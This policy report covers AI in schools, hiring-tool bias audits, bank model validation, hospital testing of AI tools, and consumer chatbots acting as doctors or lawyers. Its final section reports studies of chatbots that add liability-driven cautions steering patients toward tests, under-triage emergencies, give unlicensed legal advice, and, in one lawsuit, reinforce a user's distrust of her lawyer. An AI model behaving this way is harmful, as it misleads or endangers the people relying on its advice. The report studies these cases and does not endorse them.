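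The EU's AI Act will be legally binding. Besides grading programs, its high-risk category covers systems that decide admissions, assign students to a level of education or watch for cheating during tests. Makers will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. For education systems, they can mostly certify their own compliance. An AI detector used in an exam would probably count as high-risk, but one used on homework is harder to classify, because homework isn't a test.

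None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect a week earlier postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new date for these education uses as 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then, including grading programs, will generally be exempt until their makers change the design significantly, although those meant for public authorities have a final deadline in 2030. Researchers will have to wait at least a year to see whether the Act makes grading more accurate.

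### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts stopped judging AI products individually for safety and restricted nearly all of them for pupils. The two policies differ more than a reader would guess from the headlines. The details in the table come mainly from *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026), *No AI until high school* (Taitt) and *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026).

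| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Through eighth grade: nearly 600,000, or two-thirds of the total | All grades |
| What is restricted | Generative AI for pupils, including chatbots and AI tutors | All generative AI tools on the district's student laptops and tablets |
| High schools | Limited use, for example to learn about AI or prepare for careers | Same block as other grades |
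| Exceptions | Assistive technology for pupils with disabilities or learning English | The block applies to pupils' devices, not teachers' |
| Teachers | Can use approved tools to plan lessons, translate and write messages, but not to grade, monitor behaviour, counsel pupils in crisis or write special education plans | No comparable list announced |

Both measures cover the 2026–27 school year. Los Angeles is using the time to write new guidelines, according to *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students* (Sunil, 2026).

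Neither district appears to have published compliance figures. Compliance on school devices is probably high in Los Angeles, where software enforces the ban. In New York, it was still unclear days before term which tools the ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Pupils in both cities can also use a chatbot on their own phones, as Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*. The bans therefore hardly reach homework, where copying is easiest.

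Both districts had previously blocked ChatGPT, in the winter of 2022–23, but by May 2023 New York's chancellor had embraced it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy (Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

New York City's ban could become a useful natural experiment. Pupils in grades three to eight take the same tests across the state, so researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare the city with similar districts that still allow AI. But the same policy also limited screen time on individual devices, to 30 minutes a day in grades three to five and 45 minutes in middle school. If scores rose, it would be hard to tell which rule was responsible.

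### How little anyone knows about learning

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published the SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review of studies on AI in schools. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection (3%) gave strong evidence about cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 had a design that could in principle provide such evidence. Human reviewers examined 97 of those and passed 32.

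The 3% figure looks worse than it is, because many of the other papers describe how people use AI rather than measure its effects. The collection is also mostly preprints, and a language model did the first screening, so the researchers may have missed good studies. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist Deming (2026) found more than 75 studies worth reading, most of them randomised trials.

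The bigger gap is that most of the new studies of students took place in universities, and only five were in American schools. The follow-ups were also short. Some gains were still there a week later, but the review found no evidence on whether they last much longer.

Students seem to learn more when AI explains material than when it does the work for them, though neither helps consistently. One of the most informative studies, by Rismanchian and colleagues, used a natural experiment on an American maths platform, where pupils could easily paste text problems into ChatGPT but not problems with graphs. After ChatGPT came out, pupils spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and they did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. Both kinds of problem came from the same platform, so general changes such as the pandemic are less likely to explain the difference.

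Results for AI tutors vary widely. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one that seemed to help struggling middle schoolers with maths and another that lowered college students' grades. Many pupils don't use these tools at all. In the two trials in *Access is Not Enough*, nearly half of the young children who had an AI reading platform but no human tutor never opened it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. A district could meet every privacy rule and still pay for thousands of licences that bring almost no benefit.

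The evidence also fits the new rules rather badly. Under England's standards, AI tutors should give hints first. A Turkish study supports this approach: high school pupils who practised with a hint-based tutor did better in an exam than those who used an ordinary chatbot. But in a 2026 trial with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation straight away scored higher than those who got hints first. Schoolchildren may well need tighter limits on help than adults do, but nobody has shown that hints should always be the default.

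New York restricts pupils' use of AI but lets teachers plan lessons with it. In another Turkish trial, giving teachers a general AI tool lowered their pupils' motivation, even though nobody had told the pupils about it. Test scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. Most of the teachers used the tool to produce materials and made few changes to them. But an English trial found that AI saved teachers time with no detectable loss in the quality of their lesson plans.

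Vendors could easily meet a loose requirement to provide evidence before purchase. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that each of 39 papers pooling earlier studies found substantial benefits from AI in education. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, audited 14 of them and found serious conceptual and statistical flaws. One underlying study compared nursing students who had three extra hours of AI-assisted teaching a week with students who had no extra sessions. A company could cite any of these papers in a bid, and a procurement officer would be unlikely to spot the flaws.

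### Which rules shape school products?

School versions of AI tools differ from the ordinary ones. The timing of each feature gives some idea of whether a rule caused it.

| Feature | Rule that might explain it | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of 13 | Federal rules on children's data | Well, since the law uses the same age |
| No training on pupils' data | Student-records contracts and state privacy laws | Partly, since AI companies make similar promises to business customers |
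| Teacher dashboards | English standards | Poorly, since Khan Academy's AI tutor let teachers see pupils' chats in 2023 |
| Hints before answers | English standards of January 2026 | Poorly, since Khan Academy had this in 2023 and ChatGPT's study mode came out in July 2025 |

Privacy law therefore at least partly explains the data features. The teaching features came before any rule that asked for them, probably because teachers wouldn't buy a product that does students' homework for them. The English standards may mostly have copied what good products already did, rather than changing bad ones. The Department for Education had worked with Google and Microsoft on the original framework, according to its *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*.

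The standards could still affect how strictly products apply these features. A student can switch off ChatGPT's study mode, but the English standards call for some friction or a teacher's approval before a pupil can switch to a mode that gives full answers. Time limits that a pupil can't bypass are a better test of the standards' effect, because a company that profits from heavy use has little reason to add them voluntarily. If such limits appeared in the English version of a product but not in the American one, the standards would be the most likely cause.

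## Do mandatory audits find or prevent failures?

The Los Angeles school district reviewed its own chatbot, and no outsider was required to check that review. The same is true of most AI in health care, law and education. The FDA inspects device manufacturers, and some states have people re-score a sample of essays, but American law rarely requires an outsider to test an AI tool that a hospital, law firm or school already uses.

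Hiring and banking offer more evidence. New York City has enforced a requirement for yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and American bank regulators have had guidance on independent checks of banks' statistical models since 2011.

### Who checks, and what happens next

Audits differ in who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor tests, who sees the result and what happens after a bad result. The table compares the two systems with hospitals, which mostly check their own tools.

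| | Hiring tools in New York City | Models at large banks | Predictive AI in hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays the checker | The employer or the software vendor | The bank, though government examiners can look at the work | The hospital |
| What they test | Selection rates by sex and race | Design, results and continuing performance | Whatever the hospital chooses |
| Who sees the result | Anyone, in summary | The bank and its examiners | Usually only the hospital |
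| What follows a bad result | Nothing under the audit law itself | The bank decides, but regulators can act against unsafe practices | The hospital decides |

An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Publishing audit results lets outsiders compare products, but it also gives firms a reason not to look for problems.

An audit's findings also depend on what the auditor can access. An auditor with only a spreadsheet of results can calculate how often members of each group passed, but can't tell why. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules mostly let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

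### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps an employer screen applicants or choose whom to promote. The employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Under DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, auditors can't have worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the city doesn't approve auditors, and the vendor doesn't have to get its product audited.

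The main statistic is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants (30%) and 100 of 500 Black applicants (20%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, but not proof of discrimination. To reach 0.8, the tool would have needed to advance 120 Black applicants.

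An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, because the audit law doesn't require any action after a bad result. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, so the published figure could help someone who sues.

The ratio also misses many problems. A useless tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample. So could a tool that rejected everyone over 50, because the law requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity. When a tool scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not reflect who gets an interview if the employer interviews only the top 5%.

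Small samples cause the opposite problem. If each applicant in two groups of 50 had the same 30% chance of selection, the lower selection rate would still be less than four-fifths of the higher one more than 40% of the time.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students looked for audits in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. After checking the results and asking employers about gaps, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, with only 11 employers having published both.

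The study can't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some didn't use such tools and others used them but could decide that the law didn't apply. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two firms could buy the same résumé scorer and only one would need an audit, because it gave the score more weight than any other factor, and an outsider couldn't see that difference.

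The public cannot tell from a missing audit whether an employer has complied, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The compliance rate would be 70% if the law covered only 20 of those employers and 7% if it covered 200.

The employers' explanations don't settle the matter. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. The law changed that employer's behaviour, but nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software treated applicants more fairly.

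Some employers apparently paid for audits and then withheld the results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had declined to publish results for a tool the law covered. One employer in New York had also taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students started searching. The maximum penalty for breaking the audit law is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, so a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing.

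### What the published audits show

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

That can be consistent with the Cornell study, where only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The 13 different reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, so even a small share of low ratios can put at least one in a large share of audits. The 53% figure shows that many employers publish unfavourable numbers, though some of those numbers may be due to chance. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone.

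Good ratios aren't very reliable either, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose white applicants advance at a rate of 30%, and the auditor knows of 200 Hispanic applicants, of whom 54 advanced. Their rate is 27%, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants didn't state their race. If *s* is the number selected, *n* the number of known applicants and *x* the number with missing data, the true selection rate lies within these limits:

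**s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)**

If all 100 were Hispanic and none advanced, the Hispanic rate would be 54 ÷ 300, or 18%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If they all advanced instead, the Hispanic rate would be 51%, well above that of white applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could examine this way might be below 0.8, though they recognise that the applicants with missing demographic data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%. The city bans auditors from filling the gaps with inferred race or sex.

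Other audits had little connection to real hiring. About 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there aren't enough real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another set of test data, every group had the same selection rate. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company's published audit may show little about its own hiring.

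Repeated audits could show whether tools had become fairer. But the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the newer reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones.

### A regulator that waited for complaints

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that DCWP, the enforcing agency, had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The agency had also received few complaints.

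Complaints would probably be rare whether or not employers obeyed the law. DCWP asks complainants to name the tool, but applicants whose employer gave no notice may not know one was used. Rejected applicants also see only their own results, and this kind of bias is visible only across a group.

The New York State comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

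The comptroller also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, but the comptroller found at least 17 potential ones in the same material, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data. The 17 are possible violations, not a count of companies found to have broken the law. The sample was also favourable, because the 32 names came from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, which left out employers that had published nothing.

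*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that DCWP fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. Their firm sells these audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The agency declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the way it had looked would not have revealed much.

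That reply came under DCWP's previous leadership. The agency has since gained a bigger budget, more staff and a research division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, is a former federal consumer-protection official with an interest in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law's poor record so far is partly due to weak enforcement, and a more active agency might get better results from the same text. It would still have to work around employers' discretion over whether the law applies.

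### Independent checks inside banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, spot money laundering and estimate losses in a crisis. Regulators expect banks to have each model validated, which means checked by someone who didn't build it. The validator examines the design and the data, compares predictions with actual outcomes and looks for signs that the model is getting worse. Most validators work for the bank, so this isn't an outside audit. Government examiners provide the outside check, and they can demand the bank's records.

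In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance, which banks and their suppliers had relied on heavily (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise to understand a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get the model changed. New York's law does not require auditors to have that standing.

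The new guidance is looser than people who cite banking as a model for AI oversight may realise:

- Banks decide how often to validate each model. Monitoring continues between validations, but its frequency is also up to the bank.
- Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.
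- It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- It excludes generative AI and AI agents.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced plans to ask the industry about its use of AI, including these newer kinds. Banking has a mature system for overseeing models that predict defaults, but no equivalent guidance yet for the kind of AI spreading fastest.

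It's hard to say how many errors validation catches. Examiners' findings are mostly confidential, and a bank has no reason to announce that it fixed a bad model before using it. The public mainly hears about failures, such as JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses of about $6 billion in 2012. Early that year the bank's own reviewers approved a flawed new model for measuring the risk of the trades involved, even though they had access to the model and the expertise to understand it. The model relied on staff copying figures between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result and made the trades look less risky.

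Examiners' powers had more effect at Citigroup. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected the bank's plan to pay money to shareholders, even though Citigroup had enough capital to pass the numerical test. One reason was weakness in how it projected revenue and losses in a crisis. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before. Citigroup couldn't increase its dividend as planned. It overhauled its planning and passed the following year. The bank clearly took the review seriously, though this doesn't prove that its forecasts became more accurate.

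### Hospitals that test their own tools

Hospitals have the patient records needed to test predictive AI seriously, as the University of Michigan showed with Epic's sepsis model. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reported on a 2024 survey that asked hospitals whether they do such testing. The table covers the 71% of hospitals that used predictive AI built into their patient record systems.

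| Type of check | Did it for at least some models | Did it for most or all models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Only about 3% to 5% of hospitals said they didn't do a given check at all. Many more couldn't say, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's technology.

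The share of hospitals that checked most or all of their models rose in a year from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. MedTech Dive reported that an earlier study of the 2023 survey found a slightly lower share for accuracy, 61%. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) calls testing on a hospital's own patients essential for showing that a model is safe and effective there.

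These figures probably overstate how well hospitals test their models. Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and they were reporting on their own work. The question, quoted in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, was about testing on data from "their hospital or health system", so a rural hospital in a large chain could say yes because the chain had tested the model on patients in a city. The survey also didn't measure the quality of the tests. A hospital that tested a sepsis model the way Epic had could still report that it had checked for accuracy.

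Hospitals were less likely to test locally if they were small, rural, independent or government-owned, or if they didn't use the leading brand of patient-record software. Many of them lack the staff for it. They also have fewer patients, so a model could perform badly for years before there was enough data to detect it. A legal duty to test wouldn't solve either problem unless somebody paid for the work or hospitals pooled their data.

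The survey's testing questions also covered only predictive AI. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of appointments. Notes are harder to test than risk scores because someone has to compare each note with what the doctor and patient said.

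### Making vendors disclose

Since January 2025 a federal rule has required vendors of certified patient-record software to show customers facts about the predictive tools they supply, so hospitals that can't test a tool can at least read about it. These facts include the tool's intended use, the data behind it, how the developer checked it for fairness and whether anyone had tested it elsewhere. The rule covers the most common source of such tools, since 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI got some of it from their record vendor. It generally doesn't cover tools that hospitals build themselves or buy separately.

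In December 2025 ONC, which wrote the rule, proposed to withdraw these requirements as part of a broad cut to its certification rules.

How much hospitals would lose without the disclosures depends on whether anyone reads them. A careful reader who knew how Epic had defined sepsis might have distrusted the accuracy figure for its first model. But a hospital that employs such a reader can probably run its own test. Disclosure would help small hospitals more if an outside group compared the products for them.

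### When audits stop being paperwork

New York's experience supports the view that mandatory audits become paperwork, but the city tested only one design, in which employers choose their auditors, decide whether the law covers them and face no consequences under it for a bad result. A field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Wright and colleagues cite among studies of fabricated data, tested a different design. The setting was much like New York's, in that factories had to get a yearly audit and each chose and paid its own auditor.

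For two years, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues changed how a random half of 473 factories were audited. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Factories then cut their pollution, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

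The Gujarat reform is the best evidence that audits can prevent harm as well as find it. Because its changes came as a package, it doesn't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. Repeat measurements work well for smoke because two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent auditors of a sepsis model or a hiring tool could get very different results by choosing different definitions, patients or cutoffs. A regulator that copied the Gujarat system for AI would therefore have to specify the test first.

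## What happens when a general-purpose chatbot does a licensed professional's work?

A regulator could specify a test to audit a sepsis model because the model does one job, but a consumer chatbot answers questions about chest pain, evictions and dinner recipes. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

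### The duties behind each answer

A man with asthma who is still wheezing after using his rescue inhaler four times might wonder if he can wait until tomorrow to get care, when he should go to the emergency department. He could ask a doctor, an FDA-cleared triage app, or a chatbot.

| | Doctor | Cleared device | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before use | Medical licence | FDA review for one intended use | None required |
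| Standard for the answer | Professional standard of care | Performance as intended | No professional standard |
| Reporting of serious failures | Mostly falls on hospitals | Manufacturer must tell the FDA | No general duty for wrong advice |
| Payment for harm | Malpractice | Product liability, in principle | Courts are still deciding |

For a legal question, the middle column would be empty, and a chatbot user is owed none of the duties a lawyer owes a client.

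The chatbot column could change if the FDA treated a health chatbot as a device. The exemption for decision support wouldn't apply, because the advice goes to patients. Like makers of fitness bands that estimate blood pressure, the chatbot's maker therefore has a legal reason to say its product isn't meant for diagnosis, however people use it.

### A chatbot before the appointment

Developers have also added their own limits, known as guardrails, such as training a chatbot to avoid naming drugs. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that these limits apply where the developer itself could be liable. A patient harmed by a recommended drug might sue the developer, but one who has an unnecessary blood test probably won't, and the developer doesn't pay for the test. OpenAI's April 2025 guidelines listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one aim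 of its models' behaviour.

Researchers ran a month-long experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 117 of its 179 doctors to an "exposed" group. A random half of the online bookings with those doctors came with a link to a chatbot that discussed symptoms and gave medical information. Patients of the other 62 doctors never got the link, so the researchers could check whether seeing chatbot users changed how doctors treated their other patients. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits to exposed doctors.

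Patients with the link to the chatbot used it before 17% of their visits. They mentioned ordinary medication in 11% of their messages, but the chatbot raised it in 59% of its replies. It attached a caution to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medication, 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without a caution 94.5% of the time.

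Doctors' decisions moved in the same direction as the advice:

| Share of visits with | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription (average 87%) | Down 4.6 points | Down 27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | Down 2.2 points | Down about 13 points |
| Antibiotics | Down 1.5 points | Down about 9 points |
| Any diagnostic test (average 23%) | Up 2.7 points | Up 16 points |
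| A return visit within two weeks | Down 1.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 7 points |

The last column is roughly the effect of the offer divided by the share of patients who took it up (4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27). This assumes the link had no effect on patients who ignored it. If the hospital's message alone made some of them more sceptical of medicine, the true effect of using the chatbot is smaller.

Total spending didn't clearly change, because patients spent less on drugs and apparently more on tests. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they welcomed information patients had found elsewhere, and prescribing fell most among heavy prescribers. Patients without the link got the same care whether or not their doctor also saw chatbot users. Three to six months later, the fall in prescribing had disappeared. Visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage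 points more likely to include a test, but that estimate is only suggestive.

The chatbot may also have weakened patients' trust in doctors. In a survey, about 84.5% of patients offered the chatbot said they would fully follow the doctor's advice, compared with 90% of those not offered it. Only 13% of patients responded, though, and hospital records show no clear difference between the groups in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests.

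### Fewer errors, or different ones?

The experiment randomised access to a chatbot but did not vary its guardrails. A chatbot with no guardrails might have had similar effects, since warning about antibiotics and suggesting a test before treatment are often good medicine. To isolate the guardrails' effect, researchers would have to give half the patients a version without them. The liability motive is also an inference, and a Chinese start-up doesn't face the same courts as OpenAI.

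Chen and colleagues have some evidence that the caution is a design choice. They gave six well-known models the patients' opening messages. All six recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, but for medication the share ranged from 10% to 56%. If the answers simply reflected the medical evidence, they should differ less than that. Some of the spread comes from wording, though. GPT-4o scored high partly because the researchers counted "the doctor may prescribe" as a recommendation.

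A guardrail could replace one kind of error with another. Suppose 1,000 people with a mild symptom consult a chatbot, and none of them is seriously ill. One version of the chatbot recommends a drug, and 30 people get a bad recommendation. A more cautious version recommends no drugs but sends 400 people for a test with a 5% false positive rate. Twenty people get a false alarm, and some of them may get treatment they don't need. The developer's count of bad drug recommendations falls from 30 to zero, while the false alarms appear in hospital records as ordinary test results.

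In Sichuan, when the chatbot was offered, about 46 fewer visits per 1,000 ended in a prescription and 27 more included a test. Overprescribing is common in China, so many of those 46 patients probably lost nothing. The records don't show how many needed a drug, and the researchers don't claim that patients were better off overall.

Chatbots can also recommend too little care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. When a patient could safely stay at home, it recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses. But in 52% of responses to emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department. It made this mistake in 28 of 32 responses about the man with asthma, one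 of the study's cases, but never with strokes and other textbook emergencies.

The 52% figure is less alarming than it looks because it comes from four descriptions of two patients, and the researchers made the chatbot choose one of four letters without asking questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave basic versions of the same four descriptions to six other models. The models recommended too little care in 17% of responses when they had to follow the original format and in 50% when they answered a patient-style message freely. Every one of those free answers told the patient to get seen the same day. In a separate asthma test, GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered in its own words. Neither study involved real patients, so the rate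 of dangerous reassurance in ordinary use remains unknown.

A guardrail can also fail in ways its designers wouldn't expect. When Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health a description of a man with suicidal thoughts, it displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses. The banner never appeared when they added normal laboratory results to the same description.

### From "I'm not a doctor" to "see a doctor"

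Chatbots have become less likely to say that they aren't qualified to give medical advice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common health questions to models released from 2022 to 2025. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single OpenAI model, but the share also fell across OpenAI's own models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

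The study reports a similar fall for questions about medical images, to 1.05% in 2025. That average is hard to reconcile with the study's breakdown, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 69% of chest X-rays.

Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, and that advice is still very common. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. An AI judge found that 85% recommended a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. Human coders were stricter about what counted as a referral, so 85% may be too high. Twenty-one models gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. There was no clear trend from older to newer models.

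The same study found that models give patients less information than they give doctors. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what to recommend, models suggested it in 92% of answers to messages written like a clinician's notes and 18% of answers to messages written like a patient's. The second figure rose to 79% when the patient asked specifically about medication. So people can usually get the information if they know to ask about medication or can write like a doctor. The models had only the wording of a message to indicate who was asking, whereas a pharmacist would want to see a prescription.

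In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with prompts based on 65 cases in which courts had found that someone practised law without a licence. The prompts requested what the clients in those cases had needed, such as a document for an immigration case. About 58% of the 26,910 responses went beyond general legal information and gave advice on the user's own situation. Newer models did this more often and recommended lawyers less often.

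The researchers designed the prompts to elicit forbidden help, so the 58% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary legal chats break the law. But the trend does fit changes in company policy. In 2023, Anthropic's principles for its Claude models favoured responses that avoided specific legal advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The 2026 version says Claude can be like a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, gave far less legal advice than Claude Fable 5, from 2026. The two models also differ in size and ability, so the policy may not explain the whole gap.

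Bringing disclaimers back might not achieve much. Denecke and Gabarron (*But it sounded confident*, 2026) showed 115 people 15 invented medical chats and asked what they would do. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. One chat gave wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision, and 36% thought the advice was accurate. The study was small and didn't vary disclaimers independently of other features, so it can't rule out that a well-designed warning would help.

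### When real people do the asking

A chatbot that passes a medical exam can still give bad advice to a patient who leaves out an important symptom. In a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public, AI models working alone identified relevant conditions in 95% of the test scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people using a source of their choice. Nature Asia reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The models tested are now old, but better medical knowledge wouldn't by itself make people describe their symptoms fully.

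Chatbots might do this work better if they asked better questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two versions of a tool built to prepare people for a doctor's visit. Google invited 5,960 American adults to take part. Clinicians rated the tool's conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient than the plain chatbot's, and about equally safe. Users of the tool also felt better prepared. The trial measured this right after the chat, so it doesn't show that their care improved.

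Chatbots also often failed to ask for essential facts in legal chats, according to four attorneys who reviewed 40 of the transcripts collected by Escher and colleagues. In immigration cases, some of the steps the chatbots suggested could have made a migrant more visible to the officials trying to deport them. The clients were fictional, and there is still no trial of legal advice like the medical ones. The nearest thing to evidence on outcomes is the poor results of AI-drafted complaints in federal court, but people with weak cases may be more likely to use AI.

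### What the new laws and lawsuits would change

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, deals with how a chatbot presents itself, so a company could comply and still offer a chatbot that gives wrong diagnoses. Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare Licensing Terms* (2025) explains that the act extends existing bans on misusing health care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. Licensing boards can go to court to enforce it. Epstein Becker Green's *The AI Doctor Is Out*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the act could cover not only names like "Dr. Smith" but also professional terminology and even conversational tone.

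Some states have stricter rules for therapy. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada bans companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies can do with users' data.

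The main test case on unauthorised practice is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Chicago in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with Nippon, an insurer. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, ChatGPT reinforced her distrust of her lawyer after she uploaded his letters, and she then fired him and tried to reopen the case. Nippon is seeking $10.3 million and alleges that she filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help, ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT can't practise law because it is a tool, not a person.

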